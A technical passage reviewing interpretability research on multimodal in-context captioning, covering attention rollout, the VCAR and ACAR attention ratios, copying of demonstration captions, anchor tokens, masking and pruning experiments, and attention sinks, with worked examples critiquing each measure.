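These results don't show that rollout works in general. The profiles are averages over about a thousand texts, and they describe the influence of a position, whatever word is there. A method can get these averages right and still pick the wrong caption in a particular prompt. The researchers also changed the attention weights. They removed the content from the weights entirely for the ALiBi models, and used weights corrected for the value vectors for the others.

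Biccari and colleagues point to another limit of rollout. As its rows mix, they may converge on a shared profile, so that every position appears to draw on the inputs in nearly the same proportions. In small models that predict a person's age from blood measurements, this convergence grew stronger with depth. These models had no causal mask, so the shared profile needn't favour the first token. In captioning, convergence would give "red" and "bus" almost identical explanations, even if one came from the photograph and the other from a demonstration.

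*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) seems at first to contradict the claim about early tokens. The paper uses gradients to measure how much each position matters at each individual layer, in four text models up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with ten-word windows. The last two words accounted for 30 to 40% of the importance in early layers, and the final word accounted for nearly all of it at the top of the network. Early words mattered somewhat in the first layers and less in later ones. Shuffling the words barely changed these patterns.

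The two findings concern where information ends up and where it came from. A decoder predicts the next token from its last position, so at the top layer that position's hidden state must contain all the information used for the prediction. Some of that information may have come from the beginning of the prompt, and rollout is an attempt to trace it back.

### Demonstrations placed early or late

In a prompt with demonstrations, position alone can shift the score of a caption. Standard rollout tends to overstate the first demonstration and understate the query image, which normally comes last. Using measured values of λ should reduce this error. But if influence really is U-shaped, a demonstration in the middle may also have less effect than the same one at either end, and any correction to the measure should preserve that difference because it exists in the model.

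Images make position effects harder to account for because they take up so much of the sequence. At 576 visual tokens per photograph, the two-shot prompt with the dog, the boats and the bus has 1,749 tokens. The dog's caption occupies positions 580 to 585, the boats' caption 1,165 to 1,170, and the query image, the bus photograph, 1,172 to 1,747. The captions sit about one third and two thirds of the way through. A collapse towards the start would mainly raise the scores of the opening marker and the dog photograph. A U-shaped profile would put both captions in or near the trough and the end of the query image on the rising side. If the query image then scored higher than the captions, an unknown part of the difference would be due to the layout of the prompt.

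Reordering the demonstrations gives a partial check. If the boats' caption scores higher whenever it comes first, position accounts for at least some of its score. One could also average the scores at each position over many unrelated prompts and compare a caption's score with the average for its position.

It is not yet known how large these effects are in captioning. The studies of collapse, measured residual weights and layer-by-layer position bias all used text-only models or small synthetic networks. MAGMA is the only image-text decoder here with a rollout test, and its peaks appeared on the last two patches of the image. Neither the collapse theorem nor a smooth U-shape would predict peaks there.

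## The ratio of query-image to demonstration-caption attention

If a model captions the bus photograph "A red bus in a harbour", the bus probably came from the query image and the harbour from a demonstration's caption. To measure which source a model relies on more, Li and colleagues used attention weights to define the Visual-to-Caption Attention Ratio (VCAR). They interpret a high value as a sign that the model is using the query image, and a low value as a sign that it is relying on the demonstration captions as a shortcut.

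Li and colleagues measured VCAR in OpenFlamingo v2 and IDEFICS v1, both with 9 billion parameters. They write that they would ideally compare the attention from the generated words to each source. Cross-attention computes the two sets of weights in separate softmaxes, so they used an indirect estimate instead.

### The definition

The ratio is

$$\text{VCAR}=\frac{\text{ATT}_{V_Q\to Q}}{\text{ATT}_{C\to Q}}$$

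where $V_Q$ is the query image, *C* is the set of demonstration tokens and *Q* is the set of the last two tokens in the prompt. In the bus prompt, *Q* consists of "Output" and the colon, at positions 23 and 24. The arrows point towards the position that pays attention, which is the direction in which information moves.

The denominator is the mean weight that the two final tokens give to a demonstration token:

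$$\text{ATT}_{C\to Q}=\frac{1}{|S_{CQ}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S_{CQ}}A_\ell(i,j),\qquad S_{CQ}=\{(i,j): i\in C,\ j\in Q\}$$

Here $A_\ell(i,j)$ is the self-attention weight from position *j* to position *i* in layer ℓ. The indices are in the opposite order from those in the rollout formulas. The bus prompt has 20 demonstration tokens and two final tokens, so the mean covers 40 pairs.

The numerator requires two runs of the model, one with the query image and one without it:

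$$\text{ATT}_{V_Q\to Q}=\text{ATT}_{Q\to Q}-\text{ATT}'_{Q\to Q}$$

$\text{ATT}_{Q\to Q}$ is the mean weight that the two final tokens give to themselves and each other, and the prime marks the run without the image. The image can affect these weights because the gated cross-attention layers add image information to the final tokens' hidden states, from which the next self-attention layer computes its queries and keys. Li and colleagues treat the change in attention as an estimate of how much information flows from the image.

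With invented weights for one layer, the calculation for the bus prompt looks like this.

| Weight | With the photograph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Output" to itself | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| "Output" to the colon (masked) | 0 | 0 |
| Colon to "Output" | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Colon to itself | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the four | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The numerator is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. If each final token gives the 20 demonstration tokens a total of 0.50, the denominator is 0.50/20 = 0.025, and VCAR is 0.8.

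Each final token's attention weights sum to 1, so the weights of the four pairs can't sum to more than 2, and their mean can't exceed 0.5. The numerator therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5, however strongly the image affects the caption. This means a very high VCAR requires a very small denominator, which is possible because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero.

The equations give one value per layer, so a single figure for a model requires combining layers, and the method can change the result a lot. If two layers both have a numerator of 0.02 but have denominators of 0.004 and 0.0001, their ratios are 5 and 200, which average 102.5. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives 9.8.

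The ratio, VCAR, excludes attention to the demonstrations' images. *Watch and Learn*, a 2026 paper on visual in-context learning, summarises earlier findings that models attend to demonstration text more than to demonstration images. VCAR doesn't measure that difference, so a model could have a high VCAR while ignoring every image except the query image.

### The earlier evidence for copying

The shortcut idea predates the ratio. Yang, Wu and colleagues had noticed in *Exploring Diverse In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (2023) that demonstrations with photographs similar to the query image sometimes made captions worse. Li and colleagues, who include some of the same people, present their study as an extension of that paper.

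Yang and colleagues suspected that similar photographs make the model more likely to reuse the captions beside them. To test this, they used five human captions of one unrelated photograph as the demonstration captions and changed only the photographs paired with them. They scored each generated caption with CIDEr twice, once against the true captions of the query image and once against the five captions in the prompt.

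| Photographs in the demonstrations | CIDEr against the true captions | CIDEr against the prompt's captions |
|---|---|---|
| The query image itself | 6.7 | 192.2 |
| Similar photographs | 12.8 | 180.7 |
| Random photographs | 58.5 | 54.8 |

When the demonstrations included the query image itself, the model mostly repeated captions unrelated to that image. The captions were the same in all three conditions, so the photographs must have caused the difference. The model was an early OpenFlamingo, and Yang and colleagues warn that some findings might change with a stronger model.

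The captions still influenced the output when the photographs were random. A score of 54.8 against descriptions of an unrelated scene is high, and Yang and colleagues show outputs in which "wooden chairs" carried over from the prompt.

### How Li and colleagues score copying

Li and colleagues turned the second of those measurements into a general score, which they call short-cut CIDEr. It uses CIDEr to compare the generated caption with the demonstration captions instead of the human references. A higher score means more overlap with the prompt. They use only the first four demonstration captions, even when the prompt contains 32, to keep scores comparable across prompts of different lengths.

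Counting only the first four demonstrations can lower the score as the number of shots grows, even if the model copies just as often. Suppose a model always copies one demonstration, chosen at random. With 4 shots, the copied caption is always counted, but with 32 shots it is counted only one time in eight. The first four demonstrations are also the furthest from the query image in a long prompt. Earlier work cited by dos Santos and colleagues found that IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo tended to repeat the most recent demonstrations, which the score would miss in any prompt with eight or more shots.

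A model's caption can overlap with a demonstration's caption without being copied from it. If both images show surfers, for example, a correct caption of the query image will share phrases with the demonstration's. Short-cut CIDEr should therefore rise somewhat whenever the demonstrations resemble the query image. Yang and colleagues avoided this by pairing the photographs with captions of an unrelated scene.

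### The experiments on shots, images and captions

Li and colleagues used COCO, in a standard division with 113,287 training photographs and 5,000 for testing. They varied three things in the prompt.

- **The number of demonstrations** was 4, 8, 16 or 32.
- **The photographs** were either random or the ones most similar to the query image. To judge similarity, they compared vectors from CLIP's vision encoder.
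- **The captions** came in eleven kinds. One was simply the first human caption of each photograph. Five were machine-made: three from a small captioning network stopped at different stages of training, with CIDEr scores of about 60, 80 and 135, and two from the vision-language model itself, with 0 or 32 shots. The other five were human captions again, chosen for their similarity to one of the machine-made captions.

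This gives 88 combinations per model. For each comparison, Li and colleagues average over the other settings, so a 4-shot result is a mean over two ways of choosing photographs and eleven kinds of caption.

| Change to the prompt | VCAR | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Short-cut CIDEr | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | Higher | Mostly higher | Flat or lower | Lower | Higher in OpenFlamingo, stable or slightly lower in IDEFICS |
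| Similar instead of random photographs | Lower | Higher | No consistent gain, sometimes lower | Higher | Higher |

The result for similar photographs fits the shortcut account well. VCAR fell, copying rose, and CIDEr improved, but CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the photograph itself, did not improve. Li and colleagues conclude that the CIDEr gain comes largely from reused phrases. In one IDEFICS example, the output was almost identical to a demonstration's caption, and its short-cut CIDEr was nearly 1,000 times the score with random photographs, though that multiple depends heavily on how close to zero the smaller score was.

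Yang and colleagues report mean CIDEr scores over 4 to 32 shots for a 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo v1. The scores show how much the effect of similar photographs depends on the captions beside them.

| Captions in the demonstrations | Random photographs | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.0 | 90.6 |
| From a well-trained captioning network | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| From OpenFlamingo itself, with 0 shots | 74.1 | 70.2 |

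Similar photographs raised the score by 24 points when the captions came from a good captioning network and lowered it by 4 when they were OpenFlamingo's worst captions. We would expect this if similarity makes the model reuse the captions regardless of their quality.

Li and colleagues found that, in both of their models, poor captions did more damage as their number grew, while good ones helped. Captions from the best small network produced the highest CIDEr scores but also poor CLIPScores and a lot of hallucination and copying. When the researchers instead chose the human captions least like the network's, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr fell, its CLIPScore rose and it hallucinated less. So a prompt can improve the wording, and with it the CIDEr score, while making the description less accurate.

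Li and colleagues call VCAR a "partial proxy" for shortcuts. They write that low values often go with copying and hallucination, but that the relation isn't strict and hallucination has several causes. Their results include clear exceptions. In OpenFlamingo, adding demonstrations raised both VCAR and hallucination. IDEFICS has a much higher VCAR than OpenFlamingo, yet similar photographs increased its copying and hallucination more than OpenFlamingo's.

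### Two tokens before the caption starts

VCAR measures attention from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In the bus prompt, the calculation at the colon produces the probabilities for the caption's first token, while the calculation at "Output" produces probabilities for the colon, which is already in the prompt.

The first token of a caption is often "A", whether the image shows a bus or a dog. If the model goes on to write "A red bus in a harbour", with "harbour" copied from a demonstration caption, it generates the copied word five tokens later, in a calculation that VCAR doesn't include. By then, attention could have shifted between the image and the captions.

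The final prompt tokens may still affect later words, because the colon's hidden state can hold information about the whole scene and every later position can attend to it. But VCAR doesn't measure whether that happens. A measurement for "harbour" would use the attention row of the position just before it, and a measurement for the whole caption would average over all the rows that produced a word.

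### What the difference between two runs registers

Attention among the final tokens can decrease when the prompt includes the image. If the mean in the example had been 0.14 without the photograph and 0.12 with it, the numerator would be −0.02 and VCAR would be −0.8. A negative value can't be a share, even though the photograph changed the weights by as much as before. Averaging over prompts makes this worse, because numerators of +0.02 and −0.02 cancel to zero.

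The image can affect the caption even when the numerator is zero. The cross-attention layers could write "bus" into the colon's hidden state, and the residual connection could carry it to the top of the network without changing any self-attention weight. VCAR would then be 0 even though the caption depended entirely on the photograph.

The difference also includes every other effect of removing the image on the model. The weights in a row add up to 1, so the final tokens may attend more to themselves only because they attend less to the marker that opens the prompt. That would raise the numerator even if the weights on the captions hadn't changed.

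Li and colleagues say only that the second run omits the query image, which could be done in several ways. One could replace the photograph with a black square, but the cross-attention weights would still add up to 1 over the square's 64 visual tokens, and the content of those tokens would still enter the hidden states. One could also switch off cross-attention for the final tokens, or delete the photograph along with its image marker.

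In this architecture, each text token cross-attends to the last image before it, so if the bus and its marker were deleted, "Output" and the colon would attend to the boats. The numerator would then compare the bus with the boats rather than with no image. If the last demonstration image resembled the query image, as it would when the demonstrations use similar photographs, the two runs would differ less, and VCAR would fall for that reason alone. If Li and colleagues removed the image this way, part of their retrieval result comes from the method itself.

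There is some evidence that it matters whether an image is blacked out or removed. When dos Santos and colleagues blacked out the demonstration photographs, the base version of Idefics2 captioned about as well as before. When they removed the photographs entirely, its CIDEr dropped sharply, especially with few shots. They suspect that removal broke the alternation of images and text used in training. Removing a query image could have the same effect, although they tested a different architecture and left the query image in place.

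### Which tokens count as context

Li and colleagues describe the set *C* in two ways. They first exclude what they call anchor tokens, which include the image markers, the full stops that end the captions and the markers that close each demonstration. A few lines later, they describe *C* as the set of all demonstration tokens, and the formula for VCAR doesn't remove any tokens from it.

In the bus prompt, six of the 20 demonstration tokens are anchors. If the anchors receive 0.35 of the 0.50 that each final token gives to the demonstrations, the other 14 tokens share 0.15, an average of 0.0107 each. Using only those 14 tokens in the denominator and keeping the numerator at 0.02 raises VCAR from 0.8 to 1.87. A reader who takes 1 as the dividing line would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same attention weights, depending on whether the anchors are included.

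This could also affect the comparison between the two models. Li and colleagues found that anchor tokens receive more attention in IDEFICS than in OpenFlamingo, so leaving them out would shrink the denominator more in IDEFICS and raise its VCAR more. Even then, four of the 14 tokens left in *C* would be the words "Output" and the colons that follow them, rather than caption text.

### Longer prompts and the denominator

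The denominator is a mean per token, so it depends on how many tokens share the attention. Let *N* be the numerator, *n* the number of context tokens and *T* the total weight that a final token gives to all of them, averaged over the two final tokens. Then

$$\text{VCAR}=\frac{N}{T/n}=\frac{N\,n}{T}$$

If *N* and *T* stay the same, VCAR grows in proportion to the length of the demonstrations. Li and colleagues give an average of 1,046 tokens for a 32-shot prompt, so a 4-shot prompt would have about an eighth of that, or 130. We can assume that *N* is 0.02 and *T* is 0.4 for both prompts and, for simplicity, treat the whole prompt as context.

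| Context tokens | Mean weight per token | VCAR |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.0031 | 6.5 |
| 1,046 | 0.00038 | 52 |

VCAR rises from 6.5 to 52 even though the final tokens give the demonstrations the same total attention and the image has the same measured effect. Letting *T* grow doesn't remove the problem, because *T* can't exceed 1. With *N* at 0.02, the longer prompt's VCAR is therefore at least 20.9, more than three times the shorter prompt's.

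Li and colleagues report that VCAR rises with the number of shots and interpret the rise as greater use of the query image. The formula alone could produce such a rise, but it may not have done so, because the numerator may also change with prompt length. With more tokens in the prompt, the final two may retain less weight, and if *N* fell to 0.0025 while *T* stayed at 0.4, VCAR would remain at 6.5. Separate values for *N* and *T* at each shot count would show whether the formula caused the rise. Dividing by the total *T* instead of the mean would remove the factor *n*.

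A related measure changes with token count in practice. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio of mean attention per text token to mean attention per non-text token, then repeated the non-text tokens without adding new content. With ten copies, the ratio in the last two layers rose from 1.16 to 8.70 in an audio model, from 3.52 to 16.25 in a time-series model and from 0.20 to 1.35 in a graph model. These 4.6-fold to 7.5-fold increases are somewhat smaller than the tenfold increase that dilution alone would produce. New demonstrations add content as well as length, so the effect on VCAR could be larger or smaller.

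The comparison between random and similar photographs is more reliable, because both prompts have the same number of demonstrations and roughly the same length. I would put more weight on the fall in VCAR with similar photographs than on its rise with more shots, provided that removing the query image didn't cause the fall.

### Below 1 in OpenFlamingo, in the tens in IDEFICS

The largest difference in the study is between the models. OpenFlamingo's VCAR stays below 1, while IDEFICS has values in the tens. Li and colleagues take this to mean that OpenFlamingo makes minimal use of visual information and IDEFICS relies on the image extensively.

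A VCAR of 1 is not a special threshold. It occurs when removing the image changes the mean attention weight among the final tokens by as much as the average demonstration token receives. In a prompt with about 1,000 context tokens, that average is at most 0.001. A VCAR below 1 then means that the change in attention was smaller than 0.001, but it doesn't show how much the caption changed.

OpenFlamingo's scores suggest that its captions depend heavily on the image. *OBELICS* reports that the two models do about equally well on COCO with random demonstrations.

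| Model | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 89.0 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 | 98.0 |

When Yang and colleagues got an earlier OpenFlamingo to repeat captions of an unrelated scene, it scored 6.7 on CIDEr. Even with the points a caption can earn for stock phrases, a model that hardly used the query image couldn't score 99.5 with random demonstrations. So captions can depend on the query image even when VCAR is below 1.

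Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to their training data. Both models were trained partly on web pages that mix images and text, OpenFlamingo on a collection called MMC4 and IDEFICS on one called OBELICS. MMC4 contains many duplicate images, which they think weakened the link between images and text. Its documents are also shorter, which could make long prompts harder for OpenFlamingo.

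The data do differ in these ways. *OBELICS* reports that 84.3% of its images are unique, compared with 60.6% in a version of MMC4 with fewer faces. The median document has 677 tokens in OBELICS and 256 in MMC4, though Li and colleagues call these figures averages. Long prompts do seem to hurt OpenFlamingo on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. Its score there fell from 65.8 with 4 shots to 61.3 with 32, while IDEFICS's score rose from 59.7 to 64.3. On COCO, however, OpenFlamingo gained more from the additional shots than IDEFICS did.

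The number of images per document fits this explanation less well. Gao and colleagues suspected that OpenFlamingo gained less from extra shots than Flamingo because most of its training sequences contained few images. But the median number of images per document is two in MMC4 and one in OBELICS.

Several other differences could have produced the gap in VCAR:

- **Language model.** OpenFlamingo-9B uses MPT-7B and IDEFICS-9B uses LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues consider the two about equally capable, but equal capability doesn't imply similar attention weights, and VCAR consists entirely of weights from the language model's self-attention.
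- **Vision encoder.** The one in IDEFICS has 632 million parameters and learned from 2 billion image-text pairs. OpenFlamingo's has 428 million and learned from 400 million pairs.
- **Cross-attention.** Hugging Face, the company that developed IDEFICS, normalises the queries and keys in these layers, a departure from the original Flamingo design.
- **Format of the training data.** For IDEFICS, Hugging Face packed image-caption pairs one after another into sequences of 1,024 tokens, which look a lot like captioning prompts. The paired data for OpenFlamingo had a median of one image and 17 tokens per sequence.
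- **COCO itself.** The training data for IDEFICS included COCO, and Hugging Face warns that its COCO scores aren't directly comparable with OpenFlamingo's.

The last difference is awkward for the study because Li and colleagues say they passed over some other models for having been trained on benchmarks such as COCO.

Training data remains a plausible explanation, but comparing two finished models can't separate its effect from that of their other differences. Isolating its effect would require two models with the same components and training procedure, one trained on MMC4 and the other on OBELICS. *OBELICS* compares training mixtures within a single 9-billion-parameter design, but it compares its web documents with image-caption pairs, not with MMC4.

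### Computing the ratio directly

None of this indirect estimation is necessary when image and text tokens share one sequence, as they do in Idefics2. A single run then gives

$$r_\ell=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j\in V}A^{(\ell)}_{tj}}{\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j\in C}A^{(\ell)}_{tj}}$$

where *T* is now the set of positions that produce the caption's words, *V* is the set of visual tokens from the query image and *C* is the set of caption tokens in the demonstrations. The indices are back in their earlier order, so $A^{(\ell)}_{tj}$ is the weight that position *t* gives position *j*. Both sums come from the same softmax and neither can be negative. One can also restrict *T* to a single word, such as "harbour", and see where the attention went when the model wrote it.

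The choice between summing and averaging attention over tokens can reverse the result. In Qwen2.5-VL at 7 billion parameters, Wu, Tang and colleagues found that images received 54.4% of the attention to the input in the last two layers, so the ratio of image to text was 1.19. But the images had 3,584 tokens on average and the text had about 119. Per token, the text received 33 times as much attention as the images, a ratio of 0.03. Those prompts were exam questions with pictures and no demonstrations. For a captioning prompt, the ratio of means equals the ratio of sums multiplied by |*C*|/|*V*|, so it too would rise with each added demonstration unless attention to the captions grew as fast as their number of tokens.

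A directly measured ratio also need not match what the model depends on. Wu, Tang and colleagues sorted exam questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favoured text tokens over image tokens, then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the top fifth of questions by preference for text, and rose from 15% to 20% in the bottom fifth. The images therefore mattered most where they received relatively little attention. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and Wu, Tang and colleagues caution against reading their attention measures as causal.

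The closest to a direct comparison for captioning with demonstrations comes from dos Santos and colleagues, who plotted the total attention to each image and text segment in 5-shot prompts. The balance depended on the layer. The base version of Idefics2 attended to the query image and the last few demonstration images in its early layers, then to the demonstrations' captions in its middle and final layers. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave attended strongly to the captions in its early and middle layers and to the query image in its late layers. Averaging over layers could give the two models the same ratio despite this difference. In both models, the opening words of the prompt, such as "USER:", received more attention than either the query image or the captions.

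## Tokens that collect attention, and whether they carry content

Attention often concentrates on a few tokens with little meaning, such as the opening "USER:" in the prompts of dos Santos and colleagues. One common explanation is that these tokens are anchors, which gather information from the tokens before them in early layers so that later positions can read it. Another is that they are sinks, which receive large weights but contribute almost nothing that depends on the content of the prompt.

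The difference lies in the token's value vector, which attention weights don't measure. If the colon before the caption attends to a full stop with a weight of 0.4, the full stop may be passing on information about a demonstration, or just the same vector it would have after any other caption. The two terms also get mixed up, as when *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) calls the same video tokens both "visual anchors" and "vision sinks".

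### Label words in text models

The idea of anchors in demonstrations comes from text classification. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts in which each demonstration is a text followed by its label, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on identifying the sentiment of a review, the type of a question, the topic of a news story and the emotion in a dialogue. They proposed that label words such as "Positive" gather information about the demonstrations in early layers, and that the model uses this information in deep layers to choose its answer.

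To find the attention weights that matter for the answer, they multiplied each weight by a gradient:

$$I_\ell=\left|\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\right|$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention matrix of head *h* in layer ℓ, $\mathcal L$ is the loss (which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability), and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each entry of the product estimates how much the loss would change if the corresponding attention weight were zero. Suppose the final position gives the first token a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.01, and a label word a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.5. Their scores are 0.006 and 0.05, so the label word scores far higher even though it receives a sixth as much attention.

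Wang and colleagues averaged these scores over three sets of token pairs. With $p_k$ for the position of a label word and *q* for the position where the model predicts the answer, the averages are

- $S_{wp}$, from earlier text to the label words, over all pairs $(p_k, j)$ with $j<p_k$
- $S_{pq}$, from the label words to the final position, over the pairs $(q, p_k)$
- $S_{ww}$, over all remaining pairs, as a baseline.

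In early layers $S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ low. In deep layers $S_{pq}$ dominated, and both usually exceeded the baseline.

To test the gathering step, they isolated the label words by zeroing their attention to all earlier tokens. Doing this in the first five layers changed many of the model's answers, but doing it in the last five had almost no effect. Isolating the same number of random non-label words also had almost no effect. Label words therefore need access to the earlier text in the first layers but not in the last ones.

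That experiment doesn't show whether the final position uses information from the label words. To test this, Wang and colleagues treated the attention weight on each label word as a prediction of the model's answer and scored the predictions with AUC-ROC. In deep layers the average score came close to 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This correlation doesn't show that the attention causes the answer, because the model might compute "Positive" first and attend to that word afterwards. Rescaling the weights gives better evidence, because it shows that changing them changes the answers. The team learned a multiplier for the attention on each label word from four extra examples per class, and GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%.

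Their compression experiment tests most directly whether label words carry content. They ran the demonstrations once and kept only the hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They compared the result with two alternatives: the text of those words without the demonstrations, and the hidden states of random words in place of the label words.

| What the model keeps | GPT2-XL: same answer | GPT2-XL: accuracy | GPT-J: same answer | GPT-J: accuracy |
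|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 100 | 51.9 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Label-word hidden states | 79.5 | 45.0 | 89.1 | 55.6 |
| Text of the label words only | 51.1 | 38.8 | 53.5 | 40.8 |
| Random-word hidden states | 49.0 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 31.5 |
| Best of 20 random sets | 57.5 | 41.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 |

All figures are percentages, and "same answer" means agreement with the model's answers on the full prompt. The hidden states of the label words preserve much more than their text does, so they must contain information from the demonstrations. Other words do too, since the best random set in GPT-J came within about three points of the label words' accuracy. Without the formatting words, the label words also failed, and the model favoured common words such as "the".

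These results concern classification, where the answer is a label word, whereas a caption is a whole sentence with no label word. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, except in one check on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA with "A" and "B" as labels.

### Anchors in captioning prompts

Li and colleagues inspected the attention maps of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, both with 9 billion parameters, to look for anchors. Attention was fairly even in layer 1, but by layer 3 a few tokens received more attention than the rest: the start token (position 1 in the bus prompt), the image markers (2 and 12), the full stops (10 and 20) and the closing markers (11 and 21). These tokens resemble the formatting words in the text experiments more than they resemble the label words.

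To measure the pattern, Li and colleagues defined the Anchor-to-Context Attention Ratio (ACAR):

$$\text{ACAR}=\frac{\text{ATT}_{A\to Q}}{\text{ATT}_{C\to Q}}$$

The ratio divides the mean attention weight from the last two prompt tokens, *Q*, to an anchor token by the mean weight from *Q* to any other demonstration token. Anchors received more attention than other tokens in every layer, and the ratio was highest in the middle and later layers.

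ACAR covers only the second half of the definition of an anchor. It measures how much the end of the prompt attends to these tokens, but not whether they gathered any information beforehand. The text experiments used $S_{wp}$ and the isolation test to check this, but the captioning study has no equivalent of either.

A second measure, the Intra-Extra Attention Ratio (IEAR), compares attention within a demonstration to attention between demonstrations:

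$$\text{IEAR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{ATT}_I^{k}}{\text{ATT}_E^{k}}$$

For demonstration *k* of *n*, $\text{ATT}_I^k$ is the mean attention weight from its tokens to one another, and $\text{ATT}_E^k$ is the mean weight from its tokens to those of the other demonstrations. The first demonstration can't attend to later ones because of the causal mask, so its $\text{ATT}_E$ is zero and the formula as printed divides by zero. Any working version has to skip or adjust that term.

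IEAR reached about 20 in the middle and later layers of IDEFICS. The causal mask alone can't explain a value that high, because if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, IEAR would be a little under 1 with 4 shots and about 2 with 32, excluding the first demonstration. But a general preference for nearby tokens would also raise the ratio, even if attention didn't depend on the boundaries between demonstrations. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different method, finding that models compute the link between inputs and answers within each demonstration, in middle layers where the label attends to its own image.

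### Masking and pruning experiments

Li and colleagues also changed the attention and scored the resulting captions with CIDEr on COCO. In one experiment they hid every token in a range of layers except the anchors and the last two prompt tokens. In another they let each demonstration attend only to itself. They don't say which of their two models they used.

| Masking | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
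|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 101.7 | 103.8 | 104.8 |
| Only anchors visible, layers 15–30 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 101.6 | 102.7 |
| Only anchors visible, layers 10–30 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| No attention between demonstrations, layers 10–30 | 97.1 | 101.4 | 102.9 | 105.1 |

Hiding the ordinary caption words from layer 15 onward lowers the score by 2 to 3%, while hiding them from layer 10 onward lowers it by 21 to 24%. Most of the information the model uses from those words has therefore moved elsewhere by layer 15, and much of it moves between layers 10 and 15. The last row shows that demonstrations don't need to exchange information with one another after layer 9, although they may have done so earlier.

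A small percentage drop can be a sizeable part of what the demonstrations add. OpenFlamingo-9B gains only 9.5 points between 0 and 4 shots, from a starting score of 79.5. If the masked model gained about as much, the loss of 2.5 points would be roughly a quarter of that gain. The score of 74.1 would also be below the zero-shot score, which suggests that the earlier mask disrupts the model as well as removing information.

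These results don't establish that the information moved into the anchors, because the last two prompt tokens can still attend to every caption word in the first 14 layers and may already hold what the model needs by layer 15. Hiding the anchors too, from layer 15 onward, would show whether the model still needs them. If CIDEr stayed near 94.8, the model wouldn't have needed them after that layer, however much attention they received.

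*Instruction Anchor* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. When multimodal models were instructed to rely on either the image or the text, blocking the generated words from attending to the relevant source changed the output only slightly. The instruction tokens, which sit between the source and the generated words, had collected the information.

The masking also treats all anchors as one group, so it can't show whether the full stops or the closing markers are responsible for the effect, or whether masking the same number of ordinary words would have done the same. The order of the prompt narrows this down. The image marker at position 12 comes before "Two boats in a harbour", so the causal mask prevents it from holding information from that caption, though it could hold some from the dog's caption. Only the full stop and the closing marker come late enough to gather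 information from the whole caption before them.

Li and colleagues then tried to use the pattern to speed up captioning. From a chosen layer onwards, they dropped all tokens except the anchors and the last two, then restored the dropped hidden states just before the output. They tested this on 1,000 samples with IDEFICS. In the table, "cache" means the memory used for stored keys and values, in the paper's units.

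| Pruning starts at | CIDEr, 4 shots | Seconds per caption, 4 shots | CIDEr, 32 shots | Seconds per caption, 32 shots | Cache, 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 100.1 | 1.28 | 108.1 | 3.71 | 548 |
| Layer 20 | 100.5 | 1.20 | 108.0 | 3.27 | 398 |
| Layer 15 | 95.4 | 1.19 | 101.3 | 3.21 | 330 |
| Layer 10 | 61.1 | 1.21 | 70.0 | 3.20 | 262 |
| Layer 10, states not restored | 55.5 | 1.18 | 59.7 | 3.18 | 249 |

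The ordinary caption words are dispensable from layer 20 onward, which agrees with the masking results. Pruning them from that layer barely lowers the score and shrinks the cache by 27%. The cache shrinks by about half only when pruning starts at layer 10, which lowers the 32-shot score by 38 points. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that pruning halves the cache without significantly affecting performance.

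Captioning became only 12 to 14% faster at 32 shots, even though pruning cut the average prompt from 1,046 tokens to 192. According to Li and colleagues, this is likely because the model processes the prompt once and reuses the stored keys and values for later words, and because a prompt of about 1,000 tokens is too short for pruning to save much. The 192 remaining tokens are nearly twice the 99 listed anchors, which comprise 96 full stops and markers in the demonstrations, the start token and the last two tokens. Either Li and colleagues kept more than the listed tokens, or some markers consist of several tokens.

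### Image tokens that attract attention without being relevant

One reason attention lands on irrelevant tokens is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the prompt is useful to that head. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) adds that causal attention makes early tokens, especially the first, natural places for this attention, because every later position can attend to them.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found the same behaviour in image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches received high attention whether the word in question was "knife" or "cup". The hidden states of these patches had extreme values in a few dimensions, and the start token had extreme values in the same ones. For a hidden state *x* with *D* entries, they measure this as

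$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}x[i]^2}}$$

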